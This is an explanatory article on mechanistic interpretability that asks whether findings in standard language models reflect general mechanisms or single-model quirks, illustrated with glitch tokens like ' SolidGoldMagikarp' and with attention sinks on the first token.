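# Quirks of Standard Language Models Mistaken for General Mechanisms

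## Standard models and how a quirk gets taken for a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training produces this computation by adjusting millions or billions of parameters until the outputs fit the data, so researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards. For language models, they have done much of this work on a few released networks: BERT, the smallest GPT-2, the Pythia models, Llama 2 and, more recently, Qwen. A *standard model* is a released network that many interpretability studies use.

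Sharing a few models lets researchers reuse each other's tools and check each other's results on identical parameters. But a pattern in GPT-2 small might come from how such networks generally process language, or from a choice OpenAI made about how to split text into tokens, and researchers can rarely tell which by studying GPT-2 small alone. Several well-known findings turned out to come from such choices. Other patterns looked like accidents of one model but later turned up in almost all models.

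### "Hello world" in GPT-2 small

All the models named above are transformers, a network design from 2017. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, takes a text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that could come next. The text "Hello world" can illustrate the steps.

A tokenizer, a separate program that the developers fix before training, first cuts the text into tokens from a set list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones are split into fragments. The plain method wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different kinds of character,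 except for spaces. As a result, most GPT-2 tokens include the space in front of them. In an example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation (Hugging Face maintains a widely used library for running released models), "Hello world" becomes entries 15496 and 995. With a space before "Hello", the first number changes to 18435. Before training, the network has no information that the two entries are the same word.

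Each entry number selects a row of 768 numbers from the token embedding matrix. A second matrix has a row of 768 numbers for each of 1,024 positions, and the model adds the row for the token's position to the token's embedding. "Hello" gets the row for the first position, and "world" gets the row for the second. These sums are the starting values of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

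GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. A layer has 12 attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers at every position *i*: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position *j* as seen from position *i* is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √64

and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

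aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head then multiplies each value vⱼ by its weight, sums the results, maps the sum back to 768 numbers, and adds it to the residual stream at position *i*. In GPT-2, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so at "Hello" every head puts all its weight on "Hello", while at "world" it divides the weight between the two tokens. Because the weights always sum to one, a head cannot attend to nothing. This constraint matters later in the discussion of attention sinks, the heavy attention that many heads give to the first token.

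The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes them through a nonlinear function, projects the result back down to 768 and adds it to the stream.

Before either block reads the stream, layer normalization (LN) subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. One layer of GPT-2 is then

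x ← x + Attention(LN(x))
x ← x + MLP(LN(x))

The original transformer normalized after the addition instead, x ← LN(x + Attention(x)). In GPT-2's arrangement, nothing rescales the stream itself between the bottom and the top of the network, so large values can build up in it.

After the last layer and one more normalization, the model multiplies the vector at "world" by an output matrix to get 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the third token. GPT-2 has *tied embeddings*, which means it reuses the token embedding matrix as the output matrix. The same 768 numbers represent a token when the model reads it and are used to compute its score when the model predicts the next token.

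Some tokenizers, including Llama 2's, put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of every text by default. GPT-2's vocabulary has a single marker that the library assigns to both the start and the end of a text, but the tokenizer does not add it by default. Two studies can therefore run the same sentence through the same GPT-2 model with different tokens in first position, depending on whether they add the marker.

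### The standard models side by side

The table takes BERT in its smaller "base" size and, for Llama 2 and Qwen, one popular release each.

| | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | WordPiece, 30,000 entries | Byte-level byte-pair, 50,257 entries | Byte-pair, fitted to the Pile | Byte-pair, 32,000 entries | Byte-level byte-pair, about 151,000 entries |
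| Position scheme | Learned vector, added to the token's | Learned vector, added to the token's | Rotary, on a quarter of each head's coordinates | Rotary | Rotary |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0.1 (library setting) | None | None reported | None reported |
| Tied embeddings | Yes | Yes | No | No | No (yes in the smallest Qwen2.5 models) |
| Normalization | After each block | Before each block | Before each block | Before each block, without subtracting the mean | Before each block, without subtracting the mean |
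| Training data | Books and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | WebText, 40 GB of web pages | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens, exact mix unpublished | 18 trillion tokens, exact mix unpublished |

Dropout sets a random share of values to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. A rotary scheme rotates the queries and keys inside each head by an angle that grows with position, instead of adding a position vector. The distance between tokens therefore affects the attention score, but the residual stream starts out with no position information.

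BERT differs from the others in its task as well. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) let every position attend in both directions. They trained the model by picking 15% of the tokens, replacing most of these with a mask symbol, and having it predict the originals. The model also had to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. Each input begins with a special classification token, whose final vector serves as a summary of the whole text. Each token also gets a third added vector that marks which of the two passages it belongs to.

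These models became standard for ordinary reasons. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks, Google released its code and parameters, and anyone could reproduce the paper's results from the released model within an hour on one of the company's specialised chips. Many groups were therefore already running BERT when they began to study its internals. GPT-2 small was the weakest of four models that OpenAI trained, and Radford and colleagues reserved the name GPT-2 for a model more than ten times its size. But it fits on a laptop, it writes passable English, and its design is close to that of much larger successors. With Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen, researchers could download the parameters of models much closer to the chatbots people use.

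Pythia is the exception, since its makers built it for research. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, and saved 154 snapshots of each. They then repeated the training on a copy of the data with near-duplicates removed. They valued consistency across sizes more than performance. All eight models run attention and MLP in parallel instead of in sequence, a layout that engineers had adopted for very large models and advised against below 6 billion parameters. It did no visible harm, as the small Pythias matched comparable models. The input and output embedding matrices are separate because earlier work suggested that this makes a network easier to interpret.

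Because of this uniformity, a finding that holds in all eight Pythias has been tested across model sizes but under only one training recipe. Biderman and colleagues also trained each configuration from a single *seed*, the random starting point of a training run. They estimated that a rigorous study with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars and decided against it. Additional seeds for the small sizes came later.

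The name of a standard model can hide differences. The Pythia team retrained the whole suite before its final release, partly because the two largest models had followed a different learning-rate schedule from the rest. They also renamed the sizes, so the old "125M" is now called "160M". They reran their own analyses and found no significant change. The problem is worse with the GPT-Neo family. According to the Pythia team, researchers commonly treat it as one consistent suite, although its models differ in tokenizer, training code and data order.

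### Four verdicts on a finding

A striking pattern found in GPT-2 small may be a *single-model quirk*, a property of one trained model or one release that comparable models lack. The direct test is to train the same network again from another seed. A pattern is *recipe-dependent* if it appears with every seed but disappears when someone changes the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), the dropout rate, the data or the length of the training texts. It is *architecture-dependent* if it depends on the network's design, such as where normalization is placed or whether attention uses softmax. A pattern that survives all of these changes counts as *general*, but only across the range of models tested.

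Whether a finding is general or a quirk depends on how the claim is worded. "Some head in the model attends to the previous token" could be general, while "the second head of layer 4 attends to the previous token" is a quirk, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

Comparing released models is a poor way to decide between the verdicts. GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M both have 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers, but they differ in tokenizer, position scheme, dropout, tied embeddings, the order of attention and MLP, and training data. If a pattern is present in one and absent from the other, any of those six differences or the seed could be the cause. The comparison can show that a finding is not general, but determining which of the narrower verdicts is right requires training models that differ in only one respect.

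### A sample from an undefined population

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes the difficulty in statistical terms. A *model instance* is defined by its architecture, initial parameters and training dataset. Changing any of the three produces a different instance. GPT-2 small is one instance, and each Pythia model is another.

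The notation fits the four verdicts fairly well. A pattern that depends on *θ* is a single-model quirk, and one that depends on *A* is architecture-dependent. But the notation is too coarse for recipes. *D* covers the data, but the optimizer, weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and dropout have no symbols, even though two runs can share *A*, *θ* and *D* and still differ in all of these. Trott allows that further terms could extend the definition, and the first to add for the cases in this field is the training procedure.

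In most sciences, researchers who cannot examine every member of a population study a sample and infer the rest, which works only as well as the sample resembles the population. Cognitive scientists learned this after decades of drawing conclusions about the human mind largely from English speakers in rich Western countries. Interpretability researchers have a further problem because, unlike psychologists, they mostly cannot say what their population is. "Language models" might mean the models released so far, every transformer that someone could train on text, or systems of a design that does not exist yet. A circuit (a set of model components and connections said to carry out a particular task) might be universal in one of these populations and rare in another. The available models are also not a random sample, because companies and laboratories trained them for their own commercial or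 scientific purposes and copied successful choices from each other.

A researcher who only wants to know how one particular model works, say because millions of people use it, avoids the problem, since no theory of other models is needed. One could also hope for automated tools that redo the analysis on each new model, so that nobody has to extrapolate. Trott answers that the field does aim at general claims, and that even a complete catalogue of separately analysed models would need some account of why they agree or differ. His first point seems right. Papers on GPT-2 small are seldom of interest for what they show about that model, which has had no practical importance for years. In his own test, on Pythia models trained from different seeds, the time at which a simple kind of attention head formed was more consistent across models than its location.

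*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that pools the views of some thirty researchers, reports that the vast majority of the work has studied three families of models: convolutional image networks, text models based on BERT and text models based on GPT. It calls the extent to which the findings carry over to other models "a somewhat open question". Some methods have carried over, since techniques developed on transformers have worked on certain state space models, which process text without standard attention. Whether the conclusions also carry over is a separate question. Most studies stay within the transformer family, so they do not distinguish observations that are specific to a model from those that are not. Comparisons that did so would bear directly on the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that different networks learn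 similar features and circuits.

### The worm that fed alone

Biology has had the same problem with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Hundreds of laboratories use the same reference strain, N2. Its ancestors came from mushroom compost in England in 1951 and then lived in laboratories for hundreds of generations before anyone knew how to freeze the worms for storage.

N2 worms feed alone, while most wild strains feed in groups. The difference is largely due to the gene *npr-1*, of which N2 has one version and the group feeders another. Researchers at first took both versions for natural variation, because twelve other strains that several people had collected over many years also fed alone and carried N2's version. But LSJ1, a sister stock from the same compost that had grown separately in liquid culture, fed in groups. Weber, De and colleagues (2010), in *Whole Genome Sequencing Highlights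 Genetic Changes Associated with Laboratory Domestication*, sequenced LSJ1 and found only 1,208 genuine differences from N2, about what some 18 years of separate breeding would produce. LSJ1 was therefore a true sibling of N2, and N2's version of the gene had arisen in the laboratory. The twelve "wild" strains must have been N2 itself, mislabelled or mixed in by contamination.

*Changes to social feeding behaviors are not sufficient for fitness gains* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2018) dates the mutation to between 1957 and 1969. By the time of the review *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (2017), biologists had published the genomes of more than 200 wild strains, and none of them had N2's version of the gene. In *A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1 is a Major Determinant* (2014), Andersen, Bloom and colleagues swapped the wild version into N2 along with a short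 stretch of neighbouring DNA, and the average brood fell from 236 offspring to 177. They also traced differences in body size, resistance to infection and the activity of 247 genes to the same variant.

The twelve false strains have the closest parallel in language models. They looked like twelve independent confirmations but were one animal counted repeatedly. Language models also share ancestry, though less completely. Pythia uses the tokenizer from GPT-NeoX-20B, and both were trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. GPT-J was trained on the Pile too, and Meta's OPT models were trained on part of it. A pattern that appears in all four families is therefore weaker evidence than four independent results would be, especially if the pattern might come from the text or from how the tokenizer splits it.

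## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model was hardly trained on

A *glitch token* is a vocabulary entry that causes anomalous output, usually because it appeared rarely or never in the training text. The best-known example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), comes from GPT-2's vocabulary, which GPT-3 and GPT-J, an independent six-billion-parameter model, also use. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that they found such tokens while clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. To see what the tokens in a cluster had in common, they looked up the token closest to its centre. The clusters mostly made sense, but the closest tokens were often unrelated to them, and the same strange strings kept appearing.

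Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that these strings lay near the centroid, the average of all the embedding vectors, and they were right for GPT-2 small and GPT-J. A vector near the centroid can be closer to a cluster's centre than the cluster's own members are, because in a space of 768 or more dimensions most members lie far from that centre.

The models were also bad at repeating the strings. Rumbelow and Watkins showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, then gave it one of 85 anomalous tokens to copy. GPT-2 small copied 18 of the 85 correctly, GPT-J copied 17, and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, copied 43. The same models correctly copied 89, 100 and 94 of 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, so meaninglessness alone doesn't explain the failures.

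GPT-3 gave the replies that made the discovery famous. A version tuned to follow instructions answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". It responded to other tokens with insults or claimed not to have heard, and it responded to one with "You are a banana". Its replies often changed between runs, even at the setting that should always select the most probable token.

### Where the strings came from

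Some glitch tokens come from Reddit usernames. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Adinida and Smartstocks all posted heavily on r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. A fifth user, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. GPT-4 misread the token from that username, " davidjl", as "jndl" or "JDL". Other glitch tokens come from the code behind a web shop ("quickShip", "BuyableInstoreAndOnline") or from games. At least ten come from the spaceflight simulator Kerbal Space Program, and a group including " Leilan" and " Mechdragon" comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

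Glitch tokens get into the vocabulary because developers often build the tokenizer on different text from what the model later learns from. Byte-pair encoding chooses entries by their frequency in the tokenizer's text, so a username that appears thousands of times on one forum can get an entry even if it appears nowhere else. If the developers then leave that forum out of the training text, the username keeps its entry and its row of parameters in the network, but the model has no examples of it to learn from.

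Outsiders cannot check this account for most models, but the makers of StarCoder2, a coding model, published the text used to train its tokenizer. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched that text for the sources of some barely trained entries. Several came from one document that repeated a piece of placeholder Latin written without spaces. Another group, in Swiss German dialect, came from a single file of answers to a word game.

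Some entries have few or no examples even when the two texts match, because byte-pair encoding keeps the shorter tokens that it merges into longer ones. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is entry 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is entry 42,090. The tokenizer uses the longer entry wherever the full name appears, so it almost never needs the shorter one. The fragment " practition" is similar, since " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own entries. It appears only 13 times in a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, mostly in misspellings and broken words.

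### What training does to an unseen token

Suppose that at some position the network has computed a final vector h. Every vocabulary entry *i* has an output vector uᵢ and gets the score uᵢ · h, which softmax turns into a probability pᵢ. If *t* is the token that really comes next, the loss is L = −log pₜ, and its gradient with respect to an output vector is

∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. An unseen token is never correct, so its gradient is always pᵢh. Gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes its vector by

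uᵢ ← uᵢ − η pᵢ h

At every position of every training text, each unseen token's output vector gets a small push away from the current hidden state, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Unseen tokens start out with similar probabilities, so they all get nearly the same push. If two of them differ, the one with the higher score gets the larger push, which narrows the gap. Hidden states share a common component, and the pushes add up along it. The unseen tokens' vectors therefore drift together in one direction until their probabilities are so low that the pushes fade.

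The terms pᵢ − yᵢ also sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of all output vectors unchanged while the vectors of unseen tokens move away from it. Because practical optimizers rescale the steps, the cancellation is only approximate. Land and Bartolo interpret the common direction as a constant that the network learns to include in its final vectors so that it can reliably give very low scores to tokens that are never right.

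On the input side, the network looks up only the vectors of tokens that occur in the text, so an unseen token's vector has a gradient of zero. It keeps its random starting value, which is usually small, unless weight decay shrinks it further.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so when someone types a glitch token, the network receives a vector that training has shaped only to make that token improbable as an output. GPT-J has separate matrices, so it receives a vector close to its random initial value. Neither vector carries information about how the string is spelled or used. To repeat the string, the model would have to identify it from that vector and then give a high score to a token that training has made improbable.

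### Near the centre or far from it

After the first posts, some readers suspected that the closeness to the centroid was a by-product of tied embeddings. The distances that Rumbelow and Watkins published for three models with the same tokenizer allow a partial test.

| Model | Embeddings | Average token's distance from centroid | Typical glitch token's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Tied | 3.39 | 1.53, among the nearest |
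| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 1.84 | 3.33, among the farthest |
| GPT-J | Separate | 1.00 | 0.06, among the nearest |

Tied embeddings alone can't explain whether these tokens lie near the centroid or far from it, because GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL both have them and give opposite results. The derivation predicts only that unseen tokens under tied embeddings gather in a clump. Whether that clump is near or far depends on how widely training has spread the other tokens. The measured distances are consistent with a clump. The 20 nearest tokens in GPT-2 small all lie between 1.530 and 1.537 from the centroid, and the 20 farthest in GPT-2 XL between 3.32 and 3.34. Points spread evenly over a sphere would also give equal distances, but Land and Bartolo could identify GPT-2's under-trained tokens by their shared direction, which suggests a clump.

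GPT-J's glitch tokens are near the centre for a different reason. Their input vectors received no gradient and stayed small, while the trained vectors grew and spread out in many directions, so the average is close to zero.

Even in GPT-2 small, the rule fails for some strings. "quickShip" is among the nearest tokens, but "inventoryQuantity", from the same web shop, is among the farthest, at a distance of 5.23. Perhaps "inventoryQuantity" appeared in the training data often enough, always in the same boilerplate, for GPT-2 to learn an extreme vector for it.

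Pythia would be a natural fourth model, since its input and output matrices are separate, but its tokenizer leaves few glitch tokens to locate. It does show the effect of weight decay. Its training code applied the decay only to parameters in use at each step, and Land and Bartolo found that the input vectors of its unseen tokens stayed small without reaching zero. In version 1.7 of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the decay covers the embeddings, and the corresponding vectors are almost exactly zero. The first OLMo had no weight decay, and the length of the input vector did not help identify unseen tokens. The position of a glitch token in embedding space therefore depends on the training recipe and on whether the design ties the two matrices. The cause of the difference between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL is still unknown, though Rumbelow and Watkins suggested different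 starting values as an explanation.

They also wondered whether tokens closer to the centroid are harder to repeat, since GPT-2 XL, whose glitch tokens are far from the centroid, repeated them best. Three models that differ in size and training are too few to tell.

### Counting under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo turned the reasoning about gradients into a detection method. They first set aside entries that no input text can produce and entries that stand for only part of a character. Then they ranked the rest by one of two indicators. For models with separate matrices, the indicator is the length of the input vector, with short vectors as suspects. For tied models they took some entries known to be unused, averaged their output vectors into a reference u_ref, and computed each token's cosine distance from it:

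Cᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

A small distance means that the token has drifted in the same direction as the unused ones.

The last step was to test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary on the model itself. Three repetitive prompts made each token the obvious continuation, and the token counted as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% every time. To check how many tokens this shortcut missed, the test was also run on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo v1.7. It confirmed 191, of which testing only the top 2% had found 175 to 179, depending on the indicator. OLMo's training data is public, and the indicators also tracked how often each token occurred in it, over ten orders of magnitude.

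All 24 models in the main comparison had confirmed under-trained tokens, from 6 in Jamba, a hybrid of the transformer and another design, to 3,161 in Google's Gemma 2B. Llama 2 7B had 20. These tokens usually made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The count for Qwen1.5 32B is probably too low, because 2,450 of its 2,966 candidates were confirmed as under-trained and testing tokens below the cut-off would presumably have found more.

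Seven of the models use either GPT-2's tokenizer or the one built for GPT-NeoX, and they show what drives the number.

| Model | Tokenizer | Training text | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | WebText | 49 / 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | WebText | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | The Pile | 200 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | Microsoft's own data | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX, built on the Pile | The Pile | 10 / 993 |
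| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX, built on the Pile | The Pile | 14 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX, built on the Pile | OLMo's own data | 178 / 993 |

GPT-J and Pythia were trained on the same text with different tokenizers, and GPT-J has 14 times as many under-trained tokens. Pythia and OLMo have nearly the same tokenizer but were trained on different text, and the gap between them is almost as large. A poor match between tokenizer and training text is thus the main cause of under-trained tokens in these models. The few in Pythia, such as "FFIRMED", look like leftover fragments. " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes from GPT-2's tokenizer, but it is confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 and not in the GPT-2 models.

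The tab and carriage return characters appear to be untrained in GPT-2, so a prompt that an experimenter pastes from a Windows file or a table can contain glitch tokens without looking odd.

Under-trained tokens are therefore a general feature of models with byte-pair tokenizers, and their number depends on the recipe. Land and Bartolo tested only byte-pair tokenizers, not the WordPiece tokenizer that BERT uses. They expect that Unigram, which does not build tokens by merging, might give quite different results.

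Which strings become glitch tokens depends on the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo asked closed models to reformat a list of supposed passwords without changing them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o garbled many strings that are under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer. Strings that caused errors in Claude 2.1 had no effect on Claude 3, which appears to have a new tokenizer. An early Mistral model failed on Llama 2's glitch tokens, which fits other evidence that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2.

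### DeepSeek-V3 and later models

Newer vocabularies also contain glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a post from January 2025, describes a search of the vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Its author removed most of the Chinese and broken characters, which cut the vocabulary from 128,000 entries to 70,698, and asked the model twice to repeat each remaining entry. Many failures were fragments of longer words. Others were whole words from Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and a few were puzzling strings such as " Nameeee", which the model treated as emoji, symbols or acronyms. DeepSeek's reasoning model r1 sometimes treated " Nameeee" as the marker that ends its private reasoning, and its replies then stopped following the conversation.

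DeepSeek had clearly learned something about some of these tokens in training. It linked "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", with temperature, probably because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word to describe climate. The search did not examine the embeddings or include a comparison model, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has more such tokens than other models.

*What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) uses the embeddings of GPT-oss, whose parameters OpenAI released in 2025, to infer what OpenAI had trained on. Finke counted about 936 tokens with very short vectors. That is just under 0.5% of the 201,088-token vocabulary listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, which is within Land and Bartolo's usual range. A commenter objected that vector length reflects several things and indicates unused tokens only if OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings and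 kept the two matrices separate.

In October 2026, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher figures. It tested every vocabulary entry in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and classed 12–20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. Its definition is far looser. A token counts if the model fails to repeat it exactly, spell it, or count its characters, and a model can fail at spelling or counting a token it has seen millions of times. Even on repetition alone, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 11,733 tokens, about 9% of its vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B. Land and Bartolo's test was easier to pass, because it repeated each token many times in the prompt and accepted any probability above 1%. Since the tests differ, the higher figures are not evidence that under-training has become more common.

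In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues left the networks unchanged and replaced each glitch token with other vocabulary entries that spell the same text. On average this repaired 85% of the tokens, and 82% of those that had failed repetition. In their opening example, a model takes "fortawesome", a single token, for a fort-building game, but correctly describes an icon library when the name contains a space. Splitting a string makes it easier to spell and count, so part of the gain comes from easier tests. But accuracy at copying text that contained glitch tokens also rose, from 39.5% to 65.7% across five models. The same network can often handle the text when it is split into familiar pieces, so the problem lies mostly in the vocabulary entry.

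Strange output or odd geometry does not by itself show that a token is under-trained. Tang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 among the models still affected, but the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes the model making up text when a prompt refers to text below it and there is none. That behavior can be explained without a rare token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found conspicuous groups of offensive vocabulary in the output matrix of Qwen2.5 1.5B and argues that they come from words appearing too often in the training text, rather than too rarely.

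### Gods and goddesses in " petertodd"

The most interpreted glitch token is " petertodd", almost certainly the username of a Bitcoin developer. Asked to repeat it, GPT-3 once spelled out, letter by letter, "nothing is fair in this world of madness". In response to more open-ended prompts, it wrote about gods and super-beings from several traditions, and often about " Leilan", which it described as a moon goddess and protector of the Earth. Watkins wrote two long posts about " petertodd", which LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023) dates to April 2023 and January 2024. One could read the two names as a pair of mythic opposites, one dark and one benevolent, that the model had formed on its own.

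The best argument for such a reading is that the themes recurred over many runs, which pure noise would not produce. But the two tokens were under-trained rather than untrained, and a handful of training examples would have the same effect, as with "kasarangang" and the weather. Leilan is a dragon goddess in Puzzle & Dragons, where many characters are named after gods, and fan fiction about the game has her fighting Satan. Tell Leilan is an archaeological site in Syria, which may have added a link to the goddess Ishtar. The completions for " petertodd" often mentioned Bitcoin and online quarrels, so GPT-3 had evidently seen the name in its real setting.

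Anomalous tokens other than " petertodd" also prompted religious and grandiose language. When Rumbelow and Watkins gave anomalous tokens to GPT-2 XL, it occasionally produced a claim to be the most powerful entity in the universe, or the opening of the Ten Commandments. Other patterns appeared only in GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of its many thousands of completions contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that it could repeat without trouble. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no similar pattern.

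The associations were a real property of certain GPT-3 models, but there is no good evidence that they were more than a quirk of a single model. A proper test would run the same prompts on GPT-3 with dozens of other under-trained names, then on a second GPT-3 trained from a different seed. Outside researchers can no longer do even the first step, because OpenAI never released the parameters and withdrew the models in January 2024.

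## Attention sinks: heads that attend to the first token

Nearly every prompt produces an *attention sink*, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. The sink is usually the first token, and in several of the standard models it receives about half of all attention. Researchers first described the pattern in 2019, when many were examining attention for signs of grammar.

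### Separators in BERT, first words in GPT-2

An attention map shows the weights aᵢⱼ that one head computes for one text. A large weight seems to mean that one word matters to another. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) examined the maps of all 144 heads in BERT base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Some heads tracked grammar. In one, direct objects attended most to their verbs 86.8% of the time, and in another, determiners such as "the" attended most to their nouns 94.3% of the time.

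In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator token, which BERT's input format places after each of its two passages. If attention were spread evenly over the 128 tokens, the two separators would get 1/64 of it. This pattern could easily be mistaken for linguistic behavior, because the separator marks a boundary, and a summary of each passage stored there could have helped BERT judge whether one followed the other. In the last layers, full stops and commas, which also mark boundaries, got the most attention.

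Clark and colleagues tested the idea that separators summarize the passage, which would require heads to attend broadly over the passage when computing a separator's vector. Instead, more than 90% of the attention from separators went to separators. They proposed that attending to a separator is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. The head for direct objects fits this proposal, since words other than nouns, to which the head's function doesn't apply, mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues also measured how strongly BERT's loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to separators becomes heavy, small changes in that attention had very little effect on the loss. This is good evidence about small changes, but it doesn't show what removing the separators would do.

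GPT-2 small has no separators, and its heads attend to the first token instead. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), Vig and Belinkov ran it on Wikipedia sentences and found that on average 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. Each input was a single sentence, so the first token was an ordinary word, often the subject or an article. Vig and Belinkov concluded that heads attend there by default when no other token is relevant. They called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis of syntax. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) suggested giving models a dedicated null position so that attention to the first word would be meaningful.

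### Why an idle head needs a sink

A head must always attend to some token, even when none is relevant. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 tokens a score of 0. Each token then gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of the 1,000 value vectors to the residual stream. That average is noise if the head has nothing useful to contribute at this position.

Now suppose the first token scores 10 and the rest still score 0:

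a₁ = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 999) ≈ 22,026 / 23,025 ≈ 0.957

The first token takes about 96% of the attention, and the other 999 share about 4%. The head's output is then

0.957 v₁ + 0.043 × (average of the other value vectors)

If v₁, the first token's value vector, is close to zero, the head's output is also close to zero, even though its attention map shows strong attention to the first token.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they get high attention scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

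A head can't switch off by lowering all its scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Subtract 10 from every score and the weights stay the same. In 2023 Evan Miller proposed a small change, now known as off-by-one softmax, that removes this limitation:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sₘ))

If all 1,000 scores are −10, the exponentials add up to about 0.045, and the weights sum to 0.045 / 1.045, or about 4%. The head contributes as little as in the example with the sink, but no token has to receive the remaining weight. Since 1 = e⁰, the extra 1 in the denominator works like an additional token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. The head still has to learn to lower its scores, because at scores of 0 the weights sum to 1,000/1,001 and the change makes almost no difference.

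### What happens when the sink disappears

A model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the cache grows with every token. Keeping only the most recent ones saves memory, but *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that this ruins the output as soon as the first tokens drop out of the cache, even when those tokens are thousands of words back.

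"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" reports the perplexity of Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The model's perplexity was 5,158 when its cache held the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent.

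In the example, removing the sink takes e¹⁰ out of the denominator, so every other weight grows 23-fold, and a head that added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a full-strength average. When many heads do this at once, later layers receive vectors unlike any in training, which explains the collapse. Clark and colleagues' result for BERT is compatible with this, because small changes to a weight can have little effect even if the model fails without it.

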